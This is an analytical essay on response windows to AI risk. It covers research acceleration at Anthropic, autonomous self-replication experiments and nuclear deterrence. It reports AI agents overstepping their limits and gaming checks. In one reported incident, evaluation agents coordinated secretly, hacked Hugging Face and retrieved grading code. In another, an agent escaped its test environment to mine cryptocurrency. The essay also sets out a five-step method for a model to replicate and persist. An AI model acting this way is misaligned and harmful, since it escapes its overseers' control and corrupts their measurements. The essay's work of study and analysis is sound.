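Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2, which falls within all three ranges in the table, so the benchmark cannot show whether the company has crossed it. Scores from more models would narrow the ranges, but Anthropic would have to build those models first, and waiting for them would use up some of the time available to respond.

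The two comparisons also use different baselines. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, while METR used the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought that period might have been relatively slow for Anthropic. If so, the company could have reached twice METR's baseline without reaching twice its own.

Someone who looked only at released models would have had an even weaker case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public data could also be explained by a single jump, Anthropic's Mythos model, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a single jump much harder to believe. A foreign government could have tested every product Anthropic sold without obtaining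 the scores that made a lasting change look more likely.

### How much of it AI caused

Anthropic's threshold also requires that automated research plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them.

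Staff estimates of their own speedup were much higher. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October.

The figure of 12 measures how much faster a person completes tasks, and METR's figure of 2 measures how much faster the company's models improve. In a hypothetical ten-week project, three weeks go to writing code and seven to waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, those three weeks shrink to about two days, but the project still takes more than seven weeks, an overall speed-up of only 1.4 times. Some of the quicker experiments will also find nothing worth keeping.

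People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence about today's productivity, but it is a good reason to distrust a poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey that put the gain at fourfold, asking what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. METR treated the emoji votes as very loose evidence.

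### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A twelvefold gain is nonetheless close to what Anthropic would need, according to a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

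The calculation first assumes that AI speeds up the improvement of algorithms but not the growth of training compute. In Anthropic's example, progress at double speed produces an 81-fold gain in a year. Compute would still supply its usual factor of 3, so algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is normally three years' progress. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times the normal rate, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

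Next, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

*rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½*

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

The last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to give an increasing boost to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary boost is a factor of about ten. This estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

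A tenfold boost in this sense speeds up research more than a tenfold increase in staff would, because people working side by side get in each other's way. It is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The assumption about experiments matters most. Tadepalli's simulations of a software explosion had left out the computing power that experiments use. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026), which addresses that question, Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. If Anthropic did so, labour and experiment compute would each have to rise only two- to threefold in Cotra's formula, before any allowance for ideas becoming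 harder to find.

Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%. A rough estimate uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. If both grow at the same rate, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and multiplying that by METR's 80% puts AI's share at 44%. That could still count as a substantial cause under Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI's share also depends partly on how credit is defined. Tadepalli thinks the result favours regulatory limits on the computing power that companies use for research.

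The doubling is also evidence about whether a shortage of computing power would prevent a software explosion. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling driven by extra labour rules out the strongest versions of the claim that it would, because the shortage would already have held progress back. The doubling does not rule out a shortage that takes effect somewhat later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

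### From the February report to the November declaration

METR had warned about this kind of acceleration months earlier. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report had established it. The supporting staff survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. METR asked for other evidence, including leading indicators that would give earlier notice of a change.

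METR agreed with the conclusion partly because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, such as METR's evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

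By the next round, the company had leading indicators, which suggested it was close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August included an updated threshold for automated research and discussed an unreleased system called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered on 14 August. The report's public version said these indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

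The private version was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but readers were unlikely to guess from it that the company was within 2% of its threshold on that measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

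METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

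Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings for investors followed the question almost week by week. Zinner compared three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had designated none of its current models as exceeding it.
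- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

A day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because expected acceleration is enough to meet the test. On 6 November, Cotra had already concluded from METR's public findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

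In the filing, Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them, or give a date. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that in the earlier version the company had also said it was considering policy changes to keep people in control of model development.

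### What the redactions kept back

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause of the speed-up, its analysis of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts of how future models will score. The declaration of 10 November depended on forecasts of this sort.

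Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, conceded that the cuts made METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify. He defended the cuts, saying that the missing details had commercial value and that competitors might learn from them how to speed up their own research.

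There is a serious safety reason for the redactions, since a document explaining how Anthropic doubled its pace might help its competitors cross the same threshold. But the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for which reason. Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled everything, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and left researchers on both sides very uncertain. Without it, METR says, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

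A government could see the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz proposes that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment and whatever else the company knows, but a rival state has no power to subpoena the company.

### How late each observer was

Nobody knows whether Anthropic's observed progress has crossed the company's threshold or, if it has, when. METR considers it plausible that the crossing had happened by 15 July. If it happened on that date, the delays would be as follows.

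| Observer | Event | Date in 2026 | Days after 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private report calls a factor above 2 plausible | about 14 August | 30 |
| Anthropic | Declares the threshold met | 10 November | 118 |
| METR | Starts work at the company | 12 August | 28 |
| METR | Finishes work at the company | 29 October | 106 |
| Public | METR publishes its findings | 5 November | 113 |
| Rival state without a spy | Reads the published findings | 5 November | 113 |

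Anthropic had grounds for suspicion after about a month and took another 88 days to make a formal determination. Part of that delay arose because benchmarks measure finished models, so the research that produced a trend is over by the time the trend is clear. METR learned what it knew sometime between days 28 and 106, depending on when it saw and understood the relevant figures.

A later crossing would shorten all these delays. If the crossing came on 1 October, the public learned of it 35 days later. An earlier crossing would lengthen the delays, and the scores began to rise faster about a year before AP (2026) and others reported METR's finding.

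The public had hints before November. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Many well-informed people were still surprised. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Outsiders had looked for an acceleration in public data in the spring, but their evidence had other possible explanations. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year throughout, so total growth could speed up simply because Anthropic made up more of the total. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analysed the jump in ability with Mythos Preview and warned that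 the model might be an outlier. Public tests are also becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

A rival state with an agent inside Anthropic might have read the private report in August. Without an agent, it would have learned of the crossing on day 113. If its leaders then needed 20 days to decide and its hackers needed another 30 to act, as in the earlier example, sabotage would have taken effect on day 163. This would have been 17 days before the end of the 180-day window, but 73 days after the end of the 90-day window.

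Those windows, however, began when a laboratory handed all its research to AI, and a company can meet Anthropic's speed test well before that. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic plausibly approaches full automation by the end of 2027, about 530 days after 15 July 2026. On that schedule, a state that needed 163 days would have a year to spare before the handover. But it would be acting on a benchmark estimate that could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, with most of the supporting evidence redacted.

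A state that waited for the handover itself would have better grounds for acting but much less time to act. If research moved at twice the old pace, a delay of 113 days would allow about seven months' worth of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, it would allow about three years' worth.

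## The ability to replicate without human help

A system can replicate autonomously if it can copy itself to new hardware and keep the copies running without human help. A developer can test a single model for this ability in a few hours, before anyone outside the company has used the model, whereas evidence of research acceleration concerns the whole company and takes months to gather. Replication without human approval was the first red line in the 2024 Beijing statement.

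### What a replicator has to do

The process has five steps:

1. **Obtain the weights.** The new machine needs the model's weights, software to run them, and the program (often called a harness) through which the model issues commands.
2. **Gain computing power.** The system has to rent a computer or break into one.
3. **Start a working copy.** It has to install everything on hardware it may never have met, and check that the copy responds.
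4. **Keep access.** On a rented machine someone has to pay the bill. On a stolen one the copy has to go unnoticed.
5. **Resist removal.** The copies have to spread or move faster than people delete them.

The first step, obtaining the weights, is far harder for some models than for others. The weights of Claude or GPT are stored on company servers, so the model would have to steal them to copy itself. Anyone, including the model itself, can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) describes experiments in which some agents decided, unprompted, to download the weights from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, instead of copying them from the machine they were on.

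Researchers have studied the fourth step less. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study in which an experimental agent, built by scientists linked to Alibaba, broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining is one way a system might pay for its own computers. A system running on computers it had broken into would not need to pay, because their owners would be covering the electricity.

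Ability is also different from inclination. A person might launch a replicator, or a model might do so on its own initiative. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a computer cluster. In the main experiments described below, researchers told the model to replicate, so the results measure its ability to do so.

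### Why some treat it as a point of no return

A company can stop a misbehaving model by switching off the servers it runs on. Air and colleagues point out that once a model has spread by itself, people have to disable every copy to stop it.

Ordinary malware can also spread without human help. A worm copies itself from one computer to the next, but it relies on methods its author wrote into it, so a patch that blocks those methods protects every machine that installs it. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that an AI replicator could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own. It would also not need an AI company's servers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper on a prototype worm driven by an AI model, calls central safety controls such as refusals and usage limits "structurally irrelevant"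 to the worm. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, which now advises people to make their systems harder for AI replicators to infect but also, as ABC News reports in *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

This is a good argument that a replicator could be permanent, but a permanent replicator need not be catastrophic. Old computer worms linger on neglected machines for years and do limited damage. How much harm a population of AI copies could do depends on how capable each copy is and how much computing power they have between them. The response window for replication therefore depends on which outcome is feared. The window for preventing a permanent population closes when removing the copies becomes impractical, but there may be much longer to prevent them from causing a disaster, even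 without removal, the simplest remedy.

### Two verdicts in 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RepliBench that tests the steps separately. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining weights, deploying a copy, and persisting. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, seven frontier models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to install themselves on the new machines and keep their access. AISI concluded that the models could not yet perform every step, and warned that a model that passed the tests for every step might still fail to replicate from start to finish.

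Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but the benchmark counted a task as passed if any of ten attempts worked. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them will pass about half the time. A replicator that could try each step ten times might still succeed, but one that had to complete four such steps in a row on the first attempt almost never would.

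Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* and got a much more alarming result. Eleven of 32 AI systems replicated themselves at least once in ten attempts. Each system had to create a separate running copy with the same functions as the original, on a device it could reach, without instructions on how to do it. The smallest model that succeeded had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters.

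OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested stronger models on related tasks and judged the risk minimal. Pan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the harness. The companies had not published the details of theirs. Pan and colleagues' harness made the model state what it understood, what it lacked and what it planned before each action. The tests also differed. The companies, like AISI, tested component skills, including some that involved finding resources. Pan and colleagues supplied the target device, a software container on a physical server in their laboratory, and the copy did not have to pay for anything or hide from anyone.

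The Fudan study is good evidence that modest models could already copy and restart themselves by early 2025, but weak evidence about the other parts of replicating without human help. The study also included harder versions of the task, in which the target lacked software or storage, or the system was told to avoid being shut down. It recorded successes in each, but the headline figure of 11 systems comes from the simpler task.

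### Breaking in as well as copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade added the break-in that earlier tests lacked. In more than 1,000 runs, they told an agent to break into a practice server with one deliberate weakness, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The table below covers the first target. Qwen is a family of models made by Alibaba, and the figure in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

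| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they report, and the last column includes them. The larger Qwen model declined the task in 77 of 124 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. A trigger based on ability should exclude refusals, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

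The 81% for Opus 4.6 refers to planting a copy of another developer's model. To copy itself, Opus would have had to take its own weights from Anthropic, which the experiment did not test. The smaller Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best of them fits on one high-end chip.

Copying turned out to be harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but the helper agent it launched found the model files in only 26%. An earlier 35-billion-parameter model gained control in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor, at the same size, gained control in 81% and produced a working copy in 13%. A developer that tested only for hacking would overstate how close these models were to replicating, although the gap may close quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed 6% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 came out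 only nine months later. One expert, Casanova-Mazet, told Live Science that the "genuinely new" part was this rate of improvement.

A replicator must also produce copies that can replicate. Air and colleagues saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and ran it against a second target, where it succeeded 9% of the time. They then ran a successful copy from that round against a third target, where it succeeded 6% of the time. If these rates held for a system with only one try at each target, it would get through all three about once in 1,000 times. A real replicator could try again, but each failure would give someone another chance to notice it.

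In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada and did not intervene while it replicated. The model broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

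The main objection is that the targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness and no defences. The researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next target, and all four machines had the expensive chips the model needed. Nobody tried to remove the copies. The experiments therefore combined the first three steps under easy conditions and did not test the last two.

The prototype worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* partly addresses the complaint about artificial targets. According to Clark's newsletter *Import AI 467*, its creators came from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. The worm spread through a test network of Linux, Windows and smart devices by exploiting weaknesses common in real corporate networks, and it ran its model on the computers it had taken over.

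### Small models on cheap devices

High-end chips are scarce and their owners watch them, which limits how far a replicator like Palisade's could spread. In a study published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman looked at poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, to see whether a model could do without those chips.

The team first tested whether such hardware could run a useful model. They bought 15 off-brand TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's open model Gemma4-26B across them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. The model ran at less than half a token per second. At that speed, it would need more than 11 days to generate the about 500,000 tokens that models used on each task in the research tests mentioned earlier.

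They also tested whether models could carry out the steps needed to spread. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models completed the whole sequence in a simplified test on a small network of emulated devices (software imitations of real ones). Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps.

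Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match this performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They projected that small replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon after.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that critics denied the experiments showed self-replication, because the tests were simplified and the model controlling the process ran elsewhere. The second objection is more serious, because if the controlling model stays on one server, people can switch that server off. The experiments showed that a small model, Gemma, can run on TV boxes and that a larger one, GLM-5.2, can direct the spread from a proper computer. In a true replicator, the model on the boxes would have to direct the spread itself, at less than half a token per second.

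Zhou and Freeman allow for this, since they wrote that such replicators "may be possible soon after" small models catch up. They forecast that one system will soon combine two separate results. The trend in Palisade's results makes the forecast reasonable, but a small model that matches GLM-5.2 on a simplified test would still have to get past the security that the researchers removed.

The four studies tested different parts of the process:

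| Study | How the system reached new computers | Did a model copy itself from start to finish? |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, 2025 | Separate tasks | Not tested as one sequence |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers supplied access | Yes, 11 of 32 systems |
| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | Broke into undefended practice servers | Yes, up to 33% of runs |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Simplified break-in to emulated devices | No, the controlling model ran elsewhere |

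None of them measured how long copies would survive once people started looking for them.

### Sixty days of doubling

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in a matter of days. Suppose one copy starts on day 0, and the number of copies doubles every three days with nothing to limit it:

*number of copies after t days = 2^(t/3)*

There are 32 copies on day 15, about 1,000 on day 30, about 33,000 on day 45 and about a million on day 60.

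Now suppose that defenders can track down every copy as long as there are no more than about 1,000, so the response window is 30 days. If a security company notices the replicator on day 15, and internet providers take five days to agree on a response and ten more to carry it out, they finish on day 30, within the window. If the company notices on day 30 instead, they finish on day 45 and face 32 times as many copies, whereas in the earlier example of the rival state, a 15-day delay meant losing only 15 days.

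The strongest argument for calling replication a point of no return is that deleting most of the copies only delays their spread. If defenders delete 99% of a million copies, about 10,000 remain, and these grow back to a million in 20 days. To shrink the population, defenders would have to delete more than about a fifth of all copies every day until none were left.

But the same formula gives more than 100 billion copies by day 113, which is how long the public might have waited to learn about Anthropic's acceleration. There aren't that many computers in the world, so something would have to slow the growth well before then.

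The supply of vulnerable devices is one limit on replication. Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one controller), infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes. If each copy of a model needed 15 boxes, as in the Anthropic experiment, two million boxes would hold about 133,000 copies, a number the replicator would reach around day 51. A million copies would need 15 million boxes, more than seven times as many devices as Kimwolf infected. Growth would slow before the supply ran out, because more and more of the devices a copy found would already be infected. A smaller model would need fewer boxes per copy but would be less capable.

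Computing power limits what the copies could do. Stanciuc reports Anthropic's estimate that a network the size of Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia H100 chips. Palisade's larger Qwen model ran on two H100s. At the speed of the TV-box experiment, 133,000 copies would together produce fewer than 6 billion tokens a day, less than a thousandth of what Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI could generate. Such a network could be a serious nuisance and very hard to clean up, but it would be poorly suited to developing superintelligence.

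The copying is also easy to notice. Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, a model with 26 billion parameters would be a 13-gigabyte file. TV boxes in different homes do not normally send each other files that large, so internet providers could spot the traffic and quarantine the customers whose boxes are infected.

A replicator on datacentre hardware would escape some of these limits but face others. If every copy made another in 54 minutes and no attempt failed, there would be over a million copies after about 18 hours. They would need a million well-equipped but badly defended servers, and the owners, who pay a lot for these machines, would probably notice someone else using them.

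### How soon people notice rogue agents

In the example, the outcome depends on whether someone notices on day 15 or day 30. Nobody has had to track down a self-replicating AI at large, so the closest evidence comes from agents that misbehaved in other ways.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The agents entered another company's systems but did not set up copies of themselves there and keep them running, so this was not self-replication. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

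How far the activity went before it stopped bears on the response window. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes, on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code.

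OpenAI was in the best position to notice because it had designed the evaluation and was running the agents. It also had reason to expect hacking, because the evaluation tested hacking. Any alarms it had did not end the activity before hundreds of agents had joined in. Hugging Face, the victim, had a separate chance to detect an intruder, but it could not have seen the message board the agents used to coordinate.

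People outside the two companies responded even later. METR's findings appeared between two and six weeks after 19 July. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 120 days after 19 July, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. In the example, 120 days is enough time for 40 doublings. A lawsuit could not contain a replicator, although it may make the next evaluation safer.

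The incident is only loosely comparable to an escaped replicator, because OpenAI could end it by shutting down agents on its own computers and had records of what they had done. An escaped replicator's records would be scattered across strangers' machines. Internet providers and security companies would probably see it first, and they might mistake it for an ordinary botnet.

### The ability and the event

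"Autonomous replication" can refer to two triggers. The first is a model's ability to replicate, which a developer can demonstrate in a laboratory. The second is the actual spread of copies in the world. The two triggers differ in who detects them first and how people can respond.

The ability to self-replicate has an advantage over research acceleration as a trigger because a developer can test for it before release, repeat the test, and show an outside evaluator the result without revealing how it trained the model. Palisade published its test environment, so other laboratories can run the same experiment. But the result depends on which steps the test includes. An open model that passed the Fudan test in 2025 might have failed every run of Palisade's, so a rule against "self-replication" would have to specify the test, the target's defences and the number of attempts.

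Leading companies have moved away from this trigger even as the results got worse. Anthropic's safety policy at first required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. Air and colleagues recount that the company downgraded this ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and, in 2026, dropped it from the thresholds for stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects releases. This makes some sense for closed models. A model can't copy itself without access to its weights, so the company can deal with the danger by keeping the weights secure against theft.

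That reasoning fails for open-weight models, which are the ones approaching the threshold. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes how attackers can download GLM-5.2 and run it on their own machines. Z.ai's founder has said the company will probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year. Palisade's best self-copying model had 27 billion parameters, a size many organisations can train.

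Once many projects meet a trigger at about the same time, a government can no longer use it to decide which of them to stop. A rival state also has little to threaten under MAIM, since sabotaging Z.ai's datacentres would not delete the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded. For an open model, the useful part of the response window ends when the developer publishes the weights. Only the developer, or a regulator that sees the test results before publication, is likely to know in time that the model meets the trigger.

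Actual replication is much better evidence of danger than the ability to replicate, and many organisations could detect it. But by then the copies are already multiplying, and if the model is public, it may not be possible to tell from a copy whether a criminal, a government or the model itself started the process. A state that responded by attacking a rival's laboratory might well attack the wrong one, and the attack would not remove the copies already on people's televisions. Internet providers and device makers in many countries could remove them. In the example, they had 15 days from the first warning and spent five of them agreeing on what to do.

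## A decisive lead in capability

Measuring one project's lead over another requires information about both, whereas a laboratory can test for the ability to replicate by examining a single model.

A lead big enough to end the contest is called a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defines it as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination, but doesn't specify how long the domination has to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition by a researcher named Coates, under which a state must be able to get what it wants "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in a forum's glossary, gives the example of a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

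Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of AI-enabled power. At the lower level, AI gives a state better drones and other conventional weapons. The state may dominate most contests, but its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. At the higher level, a strategic monopoly, a superintelligence produces a "superweapon" that overcomes nuclear deterrence.

How much a lead can justify depends on which level it reaches. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on technologically powerful states' ability to impose their will on weaker ones. If a rival's lead reached only the lower level, a nuclear power might lose markets, influence and small wars, but it could still deter an invasion. For a nuclear power, MAIM's claim that a rival's success would threaten a state's survival is therefore much stronger if the rival could disarm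 it.

### What disarming a nuclear power would take

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time. It must keep the defender from launching when its sensors detect an attack. It must destroy the defender's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any missiles that survive. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has prevented all this.

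Submarines are the hardest to find. A moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites carrying lasers could spot even a stationary one down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Both methods detect a submarine only briefly, so to follow every submarine continuously, the attacker would also need a fleet of autonomous underwater drones. Today's drones operate poorly on their own. The attacker would then have to sink all the submarines within minutes.

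The same radar satellites could look for the mobile launchers that Russia and China disperse in a crisis. The launchers are easy to destroy once found, but the attacker needs to know where each one is now, because it may move before a missile arrives.

Pimpale imagines a missile defence system with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States abandoned a similar idea after the 1980s because of its cost and has revived it in the Golden Dome programme.

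Cyberweapons might avoid the need for much of this hardware. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists a cyberattack that completely disables a rival's ability to retaliate as one possible route. The attacker would have to get into the networks that connect leaders to their weapons and disable all of them at once. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate after those networks fail. Pimpale thinks AI probably couldn't hack early-warning systems outright, and expects it to confuse or delay them instead.

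Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani doubt that any of these methods could be reliable enough. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, points out that nobody can rehearse a first strike or a malware campaign on the actual target. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, even a strike that was 95% effective would change little, because Russia or China could do vast damage with the remaining 5%.

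Suppose the defender has 600 warheads, roughly China's stockpile in 2025. A strike that destroys 95% of them leaves 30. A missile defence that stops 90% of those lets three through, and it would have to stop about 97% to bring the expected number below one. The attacker's leaders would have to trust the estimates for both the strike and the missile defence without having seen either work in a war.

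Patell and Guest report that Coates reaches a similar conclusion. Coates thinks a state would be unlikely to gain a decisive advantage even if it alone had powerful AI, because it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. The political scientist James Fearon also contends that AI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability (in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Perry World House, 2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

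Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge this. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a reason for humility, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence could do this. It does mean that a government could never be certain that a rival's lead was harmless.

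### How a lead grows

A project is *L* months ahead of its rival and starts to progress *k* times as fast. Over the next *t* months it makes *kt* months' worth of progress at the old pace, while the rival makes *t*:

*lead after t months = L + (k − 1)t*

If a project with a six-month lead doubles its pace and its rival keeps to the old pace, the lead grows to 18 months after a year. With a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, METR's range for Anthropic, it would grow to between about 10 and 30 months. If the rival also doubles its pace, the lead stays at six months of work at the old pace, which the rival can now do in three months.

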